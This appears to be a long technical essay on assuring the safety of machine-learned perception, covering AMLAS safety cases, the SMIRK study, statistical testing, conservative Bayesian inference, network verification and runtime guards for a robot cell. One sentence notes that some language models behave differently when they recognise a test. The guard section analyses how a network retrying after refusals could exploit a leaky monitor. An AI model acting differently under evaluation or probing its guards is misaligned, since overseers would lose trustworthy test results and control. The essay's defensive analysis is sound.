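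The trouble with premise 2 is that engineers can check data only against the kinds of variation they thought to list. Even a short list can produce too many combinations to cover. Hawkins and colleagues get 16,856 from 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, and they concede that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They ask the team to identify the missing combinations and explain why these do not matter. But the team can't identify combinations involving a variation that nobody listed. If nobody thought of workers carrying sheets of metal, the data could pass validation without a single example.

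A separate team can help by trying to break the detector, because its members may think of things the developers did not. Engineers can also narrow the operating domain if someone enforces the limits. For example, "adult staff, no visitors" is credible only if the door is locked. But engineers can't exclude kneeling people from this cell, because workers kneel to clear jams.

Premise 3 goes beyond what any test result can show. Good performance on the verification data shows only that the model did well on those images, and a limit of one missed entry in ten million is far too low for a test set of ordinary size to confirm. Mathematical proofs often establish only that small changes in pixel values will not change the output for one particular image, which, as Hawkins and colleagues say, reveals little about performance in rain. Engineers can claim less for the detector and get the rest of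 the risk reduction from conventional equipment. AMLAS allows for this when engineers assign requirements to the component.

Premise 4 can become false when the factory changes, for example when the company buys new overalls, replaces the lamps or moves the conveyor. AMLAS requires the system to monitor its key assumptions and respond when one fails. A light meter can monitor the lighting, but nobody can measure the miss rate as directly. Habli and colleagues observe that an image classifier's performance in service is hard to assess because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. If the cell had another reliable way to tell who is in the zone, the engineers could use it to control the arm instead. Without one, they have to rely on indirect signs and repeated trials, such as having a technician walk, bend and kneel in the zone every month with the press switched off.

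### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole of AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. The team, from Swedish research institutes and companies, published the software, the data and the safety case. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors.

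When SMIRK's radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with what it learned from the training images. SMIRK does not brake if that part looks too unfamiliar. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a person. The team rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. Missing a pedestrian is also likely to be fatal, but the driver still has a chance to brake.

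The operating domain is very simple. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The team tested the component on 208,884 verification images that had not been used to develop it. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model led the tests.

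| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that the complete component met all its requirements. The team also ran 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 drives towards cones, cubes and other simple shapes.

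The requirements are harder to defend than the results. The 93% figure comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of deaths. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. The test case still counted as a success because it only required SMIRK to start braking. For five-frame sequences, the specification allows failure in 1%, but the tests allowed 3%. The complete component failed in 2.3%, so it passed the test without meeting the written requirement.

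The anomaly detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The published percentages give misses as a share of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the final miss rate is 3.4%.

Over all distances, the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were images of one simulated pedestrian, a male construction worker. The team had trained the network on three other adults from the simulator's catalogue and kept him, a businesswoman and a child for verification. Misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, or about 4% of the images that show him, while misses of the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87. This is probably because he looked least like the people in the training images. The average miss rate is within its limit and does not show this difference,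 but the breakdown by type of pedestrian, which anyone can inspect, does.

Premise 2 may therefore fail in a factory whose workers wear protective clothing. Designers also need to decide what the system should do when an image looks unfamiliar. SMIRK doesn't brake in that case, and it keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once. The arm in the robot cell should slow down, because failing to detect a person could kill them, which is worse than losing a little production to a needless slowdown.

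SMIRK also did poorly with people at the edge of the image, who were entering or leaving the camera's view. The network alone missed the person in 165 of 1,031 such images (16%), and the complete component missed the person in 226 (22%). Such images are a small part of the data for a car on an open road, but in the robot cell, the arm may have to slow down as soon as someone enters the camera's view.

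Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes hardly vary, and the only non-pedestrian objects are a few simple shapes. All the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The team says nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

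The method nevertheless proved practicable but laborious. Even this tiny operating domain produced a large safety case built on 34 documents and data sets. The safety case's openness was also valuable because it lets outsiders check the claims against the figures. Commercial safety cases may not allow that. The companies in the project were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

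### Extending the case beyond the model

SMIRK's developers combined AMLAS with ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when an intact camera and an error-free program fail to recognise a child. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, addresses both kinds of hazard for AI in production cars, including random hardware faults, systematic errors and inadequate outputs. It covers the AI from its safety requirements through its data sets to monitoring on the road. Its main addition to AMLAS is the connection to a process that car manufacturers already use. It applies only to road vehicles, though the maker of a robot cell could borrow its ideas.

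DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), is a cross-industry recommended practice from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy installations. It applies claims and evidence to the whole system that contains the AI, throughout the system's life, and covers other properties besides safety. This suits an operator who buys a system with several AI components from different suppliers and needs one assurance case for all of it.

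The BIG Argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), which comes from the same university as AMLAS, extends the assurance case beyond the individual model. It links four arguments, which concern ethics, the safety of the whole system, a model trained for one purpose, and a general-purpose model. AMLAS provides the basis for the argument about the single-purpose model.

The system argument addresses AMLAS's assumption that the designers found the hazards and derived the right requirements from them. It also covers whether the system remains safe outside its operating domain. For the robot cell, this means explaining what happens if a visitor gets through the locked door. To detect people in the cell, the engineers might adapt a large general-purpose vision model that another company trained. They would then need grounds for relying on the original model, whose training data they may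 never see.

The ethics argument includes a claim that the benefits, the remaining risk and the constraints on people's freedom are fairly distributed. In the cell, the owner gains the output of an unfenced arm, while the workers risk being hit by it. That distribution would be less fair if the detector met its average miss-rate target but failed mostly on people in protective clothing. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that such principles are hard to turn into concrete requirements, and that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work, so a more complete argument is not necessarily more effective.

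### When one model sees, takes instructions and acts

Engineers can check the outputs of the cell's detector and SMIRK's network against whether there is actually a person in the picture. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements, is harder to check. If a car driven by such a model fails to brake for a pedestrian, the model may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her and produced the wrong action. Without a separate output for each step, engineers cannot easily test a claim about detection alone.

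Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose reusable argument structures for vision-language-action (VLA) driving models and apply them to SimLingo, which drives a simulated car and comments on what it is doing. They focus on the instructions given to the car. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty street but may be fatal if someone is standing behind the car. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the scene, so the safety requirement has to refer to both.

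One pattern supports the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Both divide the claim by driving situation, such as overtaking, changing lanes or waiting at an intersection.

Yu and colleagues extend HARA, the car industry's hazard analysis, to find the claims. Analysts list hazardous events and also "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car obeys a safe instruction. They don't rate safe events for severity or controllability because these involve no hazard. This can hide a danger, since wrongly refusing the instruction "stop" could kill someone. SMIRK's developers avoided this mistake by treating both unnecessary braking and missed pedestrians as hazards.

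Yu and colleagues' procedure for building the case also differs from AMLAS in the order of its steps. In AMLAS, the requirements determine what evidence the team must produce. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, engineers break down the claims and then look for suitable evidence in the system's existing documents. This can expose unsupported claims, which is one of its aims, but it may also tempt engineers to accept whatever the developers happened to measure.

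The SimLingo case applies to a car with one camera in the CARLA driving simulator. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, hostile instructions and conflicts between different kinds of input to later work, but these are difficult to exclude from a real operating domain. If the robot cell had a model like SimLingo, an operator might tell the arm to push a jammed part through the press, which is safe only when nobody has a hand in it. The data would have to pair scenes with instructions, and the engineers can list the lamps and postures in the hall far more easily than everything an operator might say.

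## What tests, proofs and field data can establish

Goal G3 in the robot cell's safety case allows the detector to miss one entry in ten million, and the only evidence that it meets this goal is a test report. The engineers could add a mathematical proof about the network, records from cells already in service, or documents showing that they followed a development standard. Each kind of evidence supports different claims and depends on assumptions that can be wrong.

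### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose the detector misses each approaching worker with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier approaches. The probability that it detects n workers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim that p is below 1 in 1,000, the engineers need a run so long that a detector with a worse miss rate would rarely complete it. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time:

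0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 approaches without a miss support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. This means that a detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the detector is good enough, because that probability also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

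For a failure rate of λ per hour, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≥ 3/λ. As a rule of thumb, the amount of evidence needed is three divided by the limit.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed | Time in one cell with five entries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 miss in 100 entries | 299 entries | 60 hours |
| Fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 entries | 2,995 entries | 25 days |
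| Fewer than 1 miss in 10 million entries (G3) | 30 million entries | 680 years |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour (the upper limit of SIL 3) | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |

The engineers can still claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 after one miss, if it is the only miss in about 4,740 approaches. But they can't include approaches that they chose because they expected the detector to fail. A deliberate search for failures, by people or by AI, may refute a claim quickly, but it can't be used to estimate a miss rate because hard cases are more common in the search than in the factory.

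Testing works well for modest claims but is infeasible for the strictest ones. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software, even if it is fault-tolerant. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, do not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that suppliers do not usually show rigorously that they have met them.

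According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for validating software at SIL 4, though the standard also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian inference can take account of how carefully the engineers built the detector, which a pass or fail on 3,000 approaches does not. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates those probabilities with the results.

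An uninformative prior doesn't help much. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). That probability is 1 in 2 for another t hours, as Bloomfield and Rushby also predict, and 1 in 11 for another 10t hours.

An informative prior is hard to justify in full. An engineer might be able to defend 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but could hardly defend a separate probability for every rate above and below that. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the belief the engineer can defend. The assessor considers every prior consistent with that belief and takes the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of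 Software-Based Systems* (2011), starting from the case of an expert who makes a claim without being certain of it.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a general formula. For n approaches without a miss, it becomes:

confidence = a(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Here a is the prior confidence that the miss rate meets the engineers' goal g, and b is the looser limit they want to claim. The worst prior puts all of the probability a at g, the highest miss rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − a just above b, where an unacceptable detector is most likely to pass the test.

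Suppose the goal is 1 in 10,000 and the claim is 1 in 1,000. The number of approaches needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on a:

- With 50% prior confidence, the engineers need 3,270 approaches, slightly more than without CBI.
- With 90%, they need 830.
- With 95%, they need none, because they already believe what the test was supposed to show.

The method therefore saves testing only to the extent that other evidence justifies the prior. It also penalises a miss heavily. Suppose the engineers with 90% prior confidence see one miss. If they assume that no detector can have a miss rate below one in a million, they need about 7,700 approaches in total. If they allow for a detector that never misses, no number of further successes will restore their confidence, because in the worst case all their prior confidence was in a perfect detector, which the miss has ruled out.

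Bloomfield and Rushby explain why CBI suits conventional software. If assessors are 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and it then runs for n hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another 10n hours without failure is about 96% in the worst case. Under the uninformative prior, it is 9%. Nearly all of the 96% comes from the assessors' initial confidence. That confidence rests on their understanding of how the system works, so Bloomfield and Rushby warn that CBI may not be suitable for systems with learned components.

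Salako and Muhammad apply CBI to learned classifiers. They would derive the prior from expert judgement of independent tests, robustness analyses, the development process and experience with comparable systems. This seems reasonable for a goal of 1 miss in 10,000. But to claim 1 in 10 million for the cell, the engineers would need something like 90% prior confidence that the miss rate is 1 in 100 million or better, and experience with other detectors seems unlikely to justify that. Even with such a prior, they would need 8.3 million entries without a miss, which would take about 190 years in one cell.

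### Assumptions behind a clean test

These numbers all hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose 30 workers each approach the arm 100 times and the detector finds them every time, but detection depends only on their clothing. The 3,000 successes then count as only 30 independent trials, which show only that the detector fails for fewer than about 9.5% of such workers.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model dependence between tests with a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure. Salako and Muhammad use a similar model for an assessor who has some doubt about independence. In their example, worst-case confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, then falls towards zero. A long run without failures may mean that the classifier is good or that conditions stayed easy. More trials of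 the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations, so the engineers need to vary the people, clothing, lighting and days.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Suppose workers kneel in 60 of the 3,000 test approaches, or 2%, and the detector finds all of them. From these 60 alone, the engineers can rule out only miss rates above about 5% for kneeling workers. If workers in the factory kneel on 20% of entries, the overall miss rate could be nearly 1%, about ten times the claimed limit.

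A test that matches the factory at commissioning may later stop matching it. The inputs in service then differ from those used in development or testing, which is called distribution shift. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that an operating domain can shift over time and produce conditions the designers neglected, and that neural networks often cope badly with unfamiliar inputs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes results for a network that researchers in Timișoara trained on German road signs. It classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese images, although the researchers kept only sign types that also exist in Germany. Testing on German images alone, however many, would not have revealed that the error rate was about three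 times as high in Belgium and about five times as high in China.

Someone also has to judge correctly whether each trial succeeded. If a reviewer of the recordings overlooks half of the misses, 3,000 apparent successes support a limit of only 2 misses in 1,000. Judging is harder when the system acts on its own output. Salako and Muhammad note that if a car's safety monitor makes it brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone must work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation that may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that these judgements are correct.

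The records should include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad compare a cautious assessor who knows only that one failure occurred with one who also knows whether it was a miss or a false alarm. In one example, the failure follows about 900 billion successes. To return to 95% confidence, the better-informed assessor needs about 10 trillion further successes, roughly 1,000 times as many as the other assessor. Leaving out the failure type can therefore make even a deliberately conservative calculation too optimistic.

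Finally, the results apply only to the version the engineers tested. If they retrain the detector on pictures of kneeling workers, it may get better at detecting them and worse at something else. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, continuous learning undermines earlier verification because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Some evidence can carry over to a new version if the engineers can justify believing the change was an improvement, but they shouldn't simply add the old version's successes to the new version's. Some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, so their test results may not carry over to ordinary use even if nobody changes the model.

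### What a proof about a network covers

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without sampling any of them. A typical robustness proof starts from one image and a small number ε. It establishes that the network gives the same classification for every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original.

Verification tools calculate limits on a neural network's output. Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Let r be such a unit, and suppose a network's score is r(x) − r(x − 0.2), with x between 0 and 1. If a tool limits each term separately, the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8, which gives a lower limit of −0.8 for the score. The tool then splits the range at 0.2, where the second unit switches on. Below 0.2 the score equals x, and above it the score is always 0.2, so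 the score is never negative for any x in the range.

Each unit that might switch can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best tools use graphics processors to calculate tight limits on the network's output, and split a case only when its limits are too loose to settle the question.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units, five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and one output for each of five possible pieces of advice. Researchers wrote ten properties specifying what the networks must or must not output for given ranges of inputs. Checking these properties across the networks gives 186 problems. The first tools took from seconds to days on each, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave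 the tools 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

The table gives the best result on several of the competition's problem sets. A tool settles a problem by producing a proof or a counterexample.

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
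| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Indoor objects, slightly moved camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Slightly larger photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |

The team behind the winning tool proposed the two sets of photographs and left out problems that a basic method could already prove. The tools now clearly handle networks far larger than ACAS Xu, but it is harder to establish whether what they prove is relevant to safety.

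A proof can support a safety case when the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can say which encounters between aircraft a range of ACAS Xu inputs covers, and whether the required advice is right for them. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, with required properties. One such property is that the estimate must change in the right direction when certain measurements change. The robot cell's brake-wear model could have a similar requirement. If a tool proved that the model met it over the whole range of motor currents in use, the safety case could rely on that proof, provided the sensor is accurate and the requirement is right.

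Engineers cannot describe all images that contain a person, so a robustness proof for the person detector covers only small changes to chosen photographs. In one of the competition's problem sets, each pixel value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. When a standing worker kneels, thousands of pixels change by much more than that, so a proof for a photograph of him standing does not apply to one of him kneeling. If the network already misses him in the kneeling photograph, a robustness proof for that photograph would establish only that it also misses him in the slightly altered versions.

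Changes that sound more realistic can be just as small. The problem set on indoor objects uses, for example, camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The bracket that holds the cell's camera probably vibrates more than that whenever the press closes.

Some researchers put a second network in front of the classifier to generate altered images, such as slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The proof then covers a range of slants instead of arbitrary pixel changes, which is closer to what engineers want to know. But it applies only to images the generator can produce. If the generator made images of kneeling workers, engineers would still need evidence that it could produce all the ways workers kneel.

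A network trained to be easier to verify may still lack proofs for most inputs. One such network correctly classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs. For 66.0% of the set, a verification tool could prove that the classification was correct and would stay the same if each pixel value changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For another network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

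The proof also depends on the tool being correct. The competition penalised eight of the 13 tools for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the tool in fourth place had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code. Rounding is another problem, because many tools model the network with exact numbers, while the installed network calculates with rounded ones. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers should at least run a second tool and confirm any counterexample on the installed network.

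### Records from service

Field operation is less artificial than testing because workers wear what they normally wear and kneel when they need to. But a useful field record needs a count of failures, a measure of exposure such as hours or miles, and a fair comparison group.

American road traffic is a very large record of this kind and supplies the human comparison for self-driving cars. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give figures of about 35,000 deaths a year and a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, which implies roughly three trillion miles driven a year. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to support a claim of fewer than ten per billion miles. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance.

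A more ambitious target makes this impracticable. Herbert Diess, as chief executive of Volkswagen, said that even a tenfold improvement on human drivers was "nowhere near good enough", and Bloomfield and Rushby consider 100 or 1,000 times better a widely accepted target. The same fleet would need 600 years to demonstrate a 100-fold improvement.

The national average is also a poor comparison for any particular fleet. It includes drunk drivers, old cars, icy roads and motorways, whereas a company may operate new cars in a few cities and keep them off the road in bad weather. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets at the same times. Less serious crashes are more frequent, so they give results sooner, but companies and private drivers may report them at different rates. A fleet with fewer minor crashes also does not necessarily have fewer deaths. The miles may come from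 several software versions, but Salako and Muhammad's calculations apply only between significant updates.

Counting failures also takes judgement. In San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her several yards. A record that assigns each accident to whoever caused the first impact would omit the Cruise car's part in this one.

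The robot cell has a more basic problem, because most misses go unnoticed. If the detector misses a worker while the arm is at the far side of the press, nobody is hurt, so the miss would not appear in an accident record. To estimate the miss rate, the engineers would need independent recordings for people to review. Salako and Muhammad describe an American field trial of connected cars whose organisers recorded video and took vehicle data ten times a second, so that analysts could identify missed alerts as well as false ones.

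Suppose the manufacturer does this in all forty cells, each running 4,000 hours a year. After five years and four million entries without a miss, it could claim fewer than 7.5 misses in 10 million entries. That is well above the one miss in 10 million that G3 allows, but the claim would still be valuable because no affordable test before delivery could have supported one as strong.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses CBI to combine road testing with evidence from design and verification, because failure-free driving alone may take infeasibly long. A staged release can also help. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system for which 10,000 hours of testing, with the tenfold gain from CBI, justify confidence in the next 100,000 hours. The operator installs only enough copies to accumulate those hours in the first year, and that year's experience then supports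 a larger second release. The cell's manufacturer could deliver two cells before the other 38, but the tenfold gain depends on a strong prior, which learned components tend to lack.

### Compliance with a development standard

Process evidence shows how the team worked. An auditor may confirm that engineers reviewed the requirements, kept the verification images away from the developers and recorded every version of the weights. These records support the assumptions behind other evidence. Without the version records, nobody can be sure that the network in the cell is the one that passed the test.

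According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Developers achieved this record mostly through code reviews, static analysis and testing. The failures that did occur came from the requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the developers had not accounted for how likely a single faulty sensor was or how dangerous it would be.

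In an industry with such a record, compliance is a good reason to expect few errors in turning the requirements into software. It is much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. The record also doesn't establish which required activities contributed to it, since aviation has experienced staff and demanding regulators too. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini call for more rigour when using evidence about the development process to assess dependability.

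The aviation record does not transfer to learned components because it depends on checking an implementation against a specification, and the detector has no specification of what a person looks like. Standards written for AI are too recent to have a comparable record. A company that follows ISO/PAS 8800 can show that it considered its data, tests and monitoring, but no large body of experience links this work to a miss rate.

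Compliance can distract engineers from better evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some meaningful cases. Standards are unlikely to require this because it isn't practical in every case, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The National Research Council (2007), in *Software for Dependable Systems*, recommends that developers state explicitly what they claim for a system, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the detector, that would mean stating a miss rate and an operating domain, neither of which a certificate of compliance has to include.

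How much confidence the different kinds of evidence justify together is a separate question. The table sets out what each can support alone.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free tests | The failure rate is below about three divided by the number of independent, representative trials | Very low rates need infeasibly many trials |
| Tests combined with prior evidence through CBI | A lower rate than tests alone support, under the least favourable prior that fits the stated belief | The prior is hard to justify for a learned component |
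| Proof about a network with a few physical inputs | The stated property holds for every input in the stated range | The property may be the wrong one, and the sensors or the tool may be wrong |
| Robustness proof for an image network | Small pixel changes to particular images do not change the classification | People and scenes vary far more than the proof allows |
| Field records | The failure rate over the recorded exposure was below a stated limit, or below that of a comparison group | Unnoticed failures, unfair comparisons and later changes to the model or the conditions |
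| Compliance with a development standard | The team carried out the required work | No established link to a failure rate for learned components |

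## Guarding a learned component from outside

No practical test, proof or service record can show that the robot cell's detector misses only one entry in ten million. The engineers can keep looking for stronger evidence or change the cell so that nobody's safety depends on the detector being that reliable.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for changing the system so that it stays safe even if the AI is wrong ("safe use of AI"), rather than trying to make the AI itself trustworthy ("safe AI"). Since nobody knows exactly how a learned component works, they would treat it as an untrusted black box and rely on a guard.

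Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, add that assurance requires predictability, so developers who must assure a network have to constrain it and may lose the abilities that made it worth using. A guarded network can be as complicated as its developers like, and can even keep learning in service, because the safety argument doesn't rely on what it has learned. In their example, a car's AI-based adaptive cruise control needs no safety claim if a separate collision-avoidance function, built from radar and simple rules, keeps the car from hitting anything.

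For the robot cell, the argument has four premises:

1. From any dangerous situation that the detector's errors could create, the guard can bring the arm to a safe state in time.
2. The guard recognises these situations without relying on the detector.
3. The detector cannot disable, delay or bypass the guard.
4. The guard is simple enough for engineers to assure by conventional methods.

If all four are true, the risk is tolerable whatever the detector outputs, and the safety case can drop its claim about the detector's miss rate.

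### Designs for a guard

A **safety bag** is a conventional function that prevents an AI failure from putting the system in a hazardous state. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists "safety kernel", "safety manager" and "emergency layer" as other names for it.

In the cell, this could be a laser scanner that sweeps the area around the arm at shin height, where it detects kneeling workers as well as standing ones. If anything comes too close while the arm is moving fast, the scanner cuts the drive and applies the brake, regardless of the camera's output. If the arm needs half a second to stop, a worker can walk 0.8 metres in that time and might stretch a hand another 0.9 metres over the beam, so the scanner must react to anyone within 1.7 metres of the arm's reach.

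The scanner and brake must meet the SIL 2 limit without help from the camera. The camera then watches a wider area and slows the arm early, so that the scanner seldom has to stop it. With five entries an hour and 4,000 working hours a year, a camera that misses 1 entry in 1,000 would leave about 20 emergency stops a year, compared with 20,000 without the camera. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem instead of a safety problem, because a miss interrupts production but hurts nobody. It is also a much easier problem, since about 3,000 entries without a miss, which would take 600 working hours, can support a claim of 1 in 1,000. This arrangement would move the camera from usage level A1 to C in TR 5469.

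A **supervisor** switches from a complex controller to a simpler one when the system approaches danger. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form, called Simplex. Engineers define a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The supervisor switches at the edge of the recovery region. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

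Suppose a neural network plans a robot arm's path and the arm must never cross a line on the floor. At 2 metres a second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm needs 0.4 metres to stop. A reaction time of 0.05 seconds adds 0.1 metres, so the supervisor must take over 0.5 metres before the line. At 1 metre a second, 0.15 metres is enough. The supervisor needs only the arm's position and speed, which conventional sensors measure. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a limit a "virtual cage" and think it would suit many robots.

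If there is no other safety function, Winther and Fredriksen require support for three claims: the monitor hands control to the old controller before the system becomes unsafe, the old controller can then keep the system safe, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Where the process is slow enough, they prefer to monitor the state of the equipment instead of the AI's commands. A monitor that checks commands will reject some that are unusual but better than a conventional controller's.

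A good guard should let engineers replace the network without redoing the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the conditions that justify this in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The guard must determine the whole set of acceptable actions without relying on anything the network supplies, the network must be able to reach the motors only through the guard, and a certified fallback must take over whenever a proposed action lies outside the set. The probability of a safety violation then has the same upper limit for every network, even one designed to exploit the guard's mistakes.

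Testing each proposed path separately does not give this guarantee. Suppose the guard wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous paths and the network may try again after each refusal. If every path the network proposes is dangerous and the guard's errors are independent, the guard has a 40% chance of accepting one within ten attempts and a 92% chance within fifty.

**The monitor for unfamiliar inputs.** Most neural networks have no "don't know" output (Doran, *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, 2020). The cell's detector must choose "person" or "nobody" even if a rag is hanging over the lens. A monitor can compare each frame with the training images and slow the arm if the frame is too different. Other monitors compare the network's pattern of active neurons with the patterns seen in training, as *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes.

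Unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of error. A network may correctly classify a strange picture or miss a person in an ordinary one. If a kneeling worker in grey overalls looks much like the sacks in the training images, the monitor will not flag him. SMIRK's anomaly detector made the opposite error, rejecting thousands of correct detections of a construction worker.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, monitor the surroundings as well. For a self-parking car, they use hazard analysis to find measurable conditions that affect its object detector, such as light, fog, rain and speed. While the car drives, a probabilistic model combines these measurements with what engineers know about the data and the network to estimate how far to trust the detector. In the cell, a light meter could serve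 as a simple version of this by slowing the arm when a lamp fails. It would help with problems caused by poor light, but not with those caused by posture.

### Can the guard be simpler?

Premise 4 is plausible for the laser scanner because its task is easier than the camera's. The scanner measures distance and stops the arm for anything nearby, whether a person, a trolley or a cardboard box, so it needs no definition of a person.

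This guard works only while needless stops are tolerable. If the conveyor starts carrying metal parts the size of a crouching person through the scanner's field, the arm will stop for every part. The engineers can then move the conveyor or build a guard that distinguishes people from parts, but that guard would have to solve the problem they used a neural network for.

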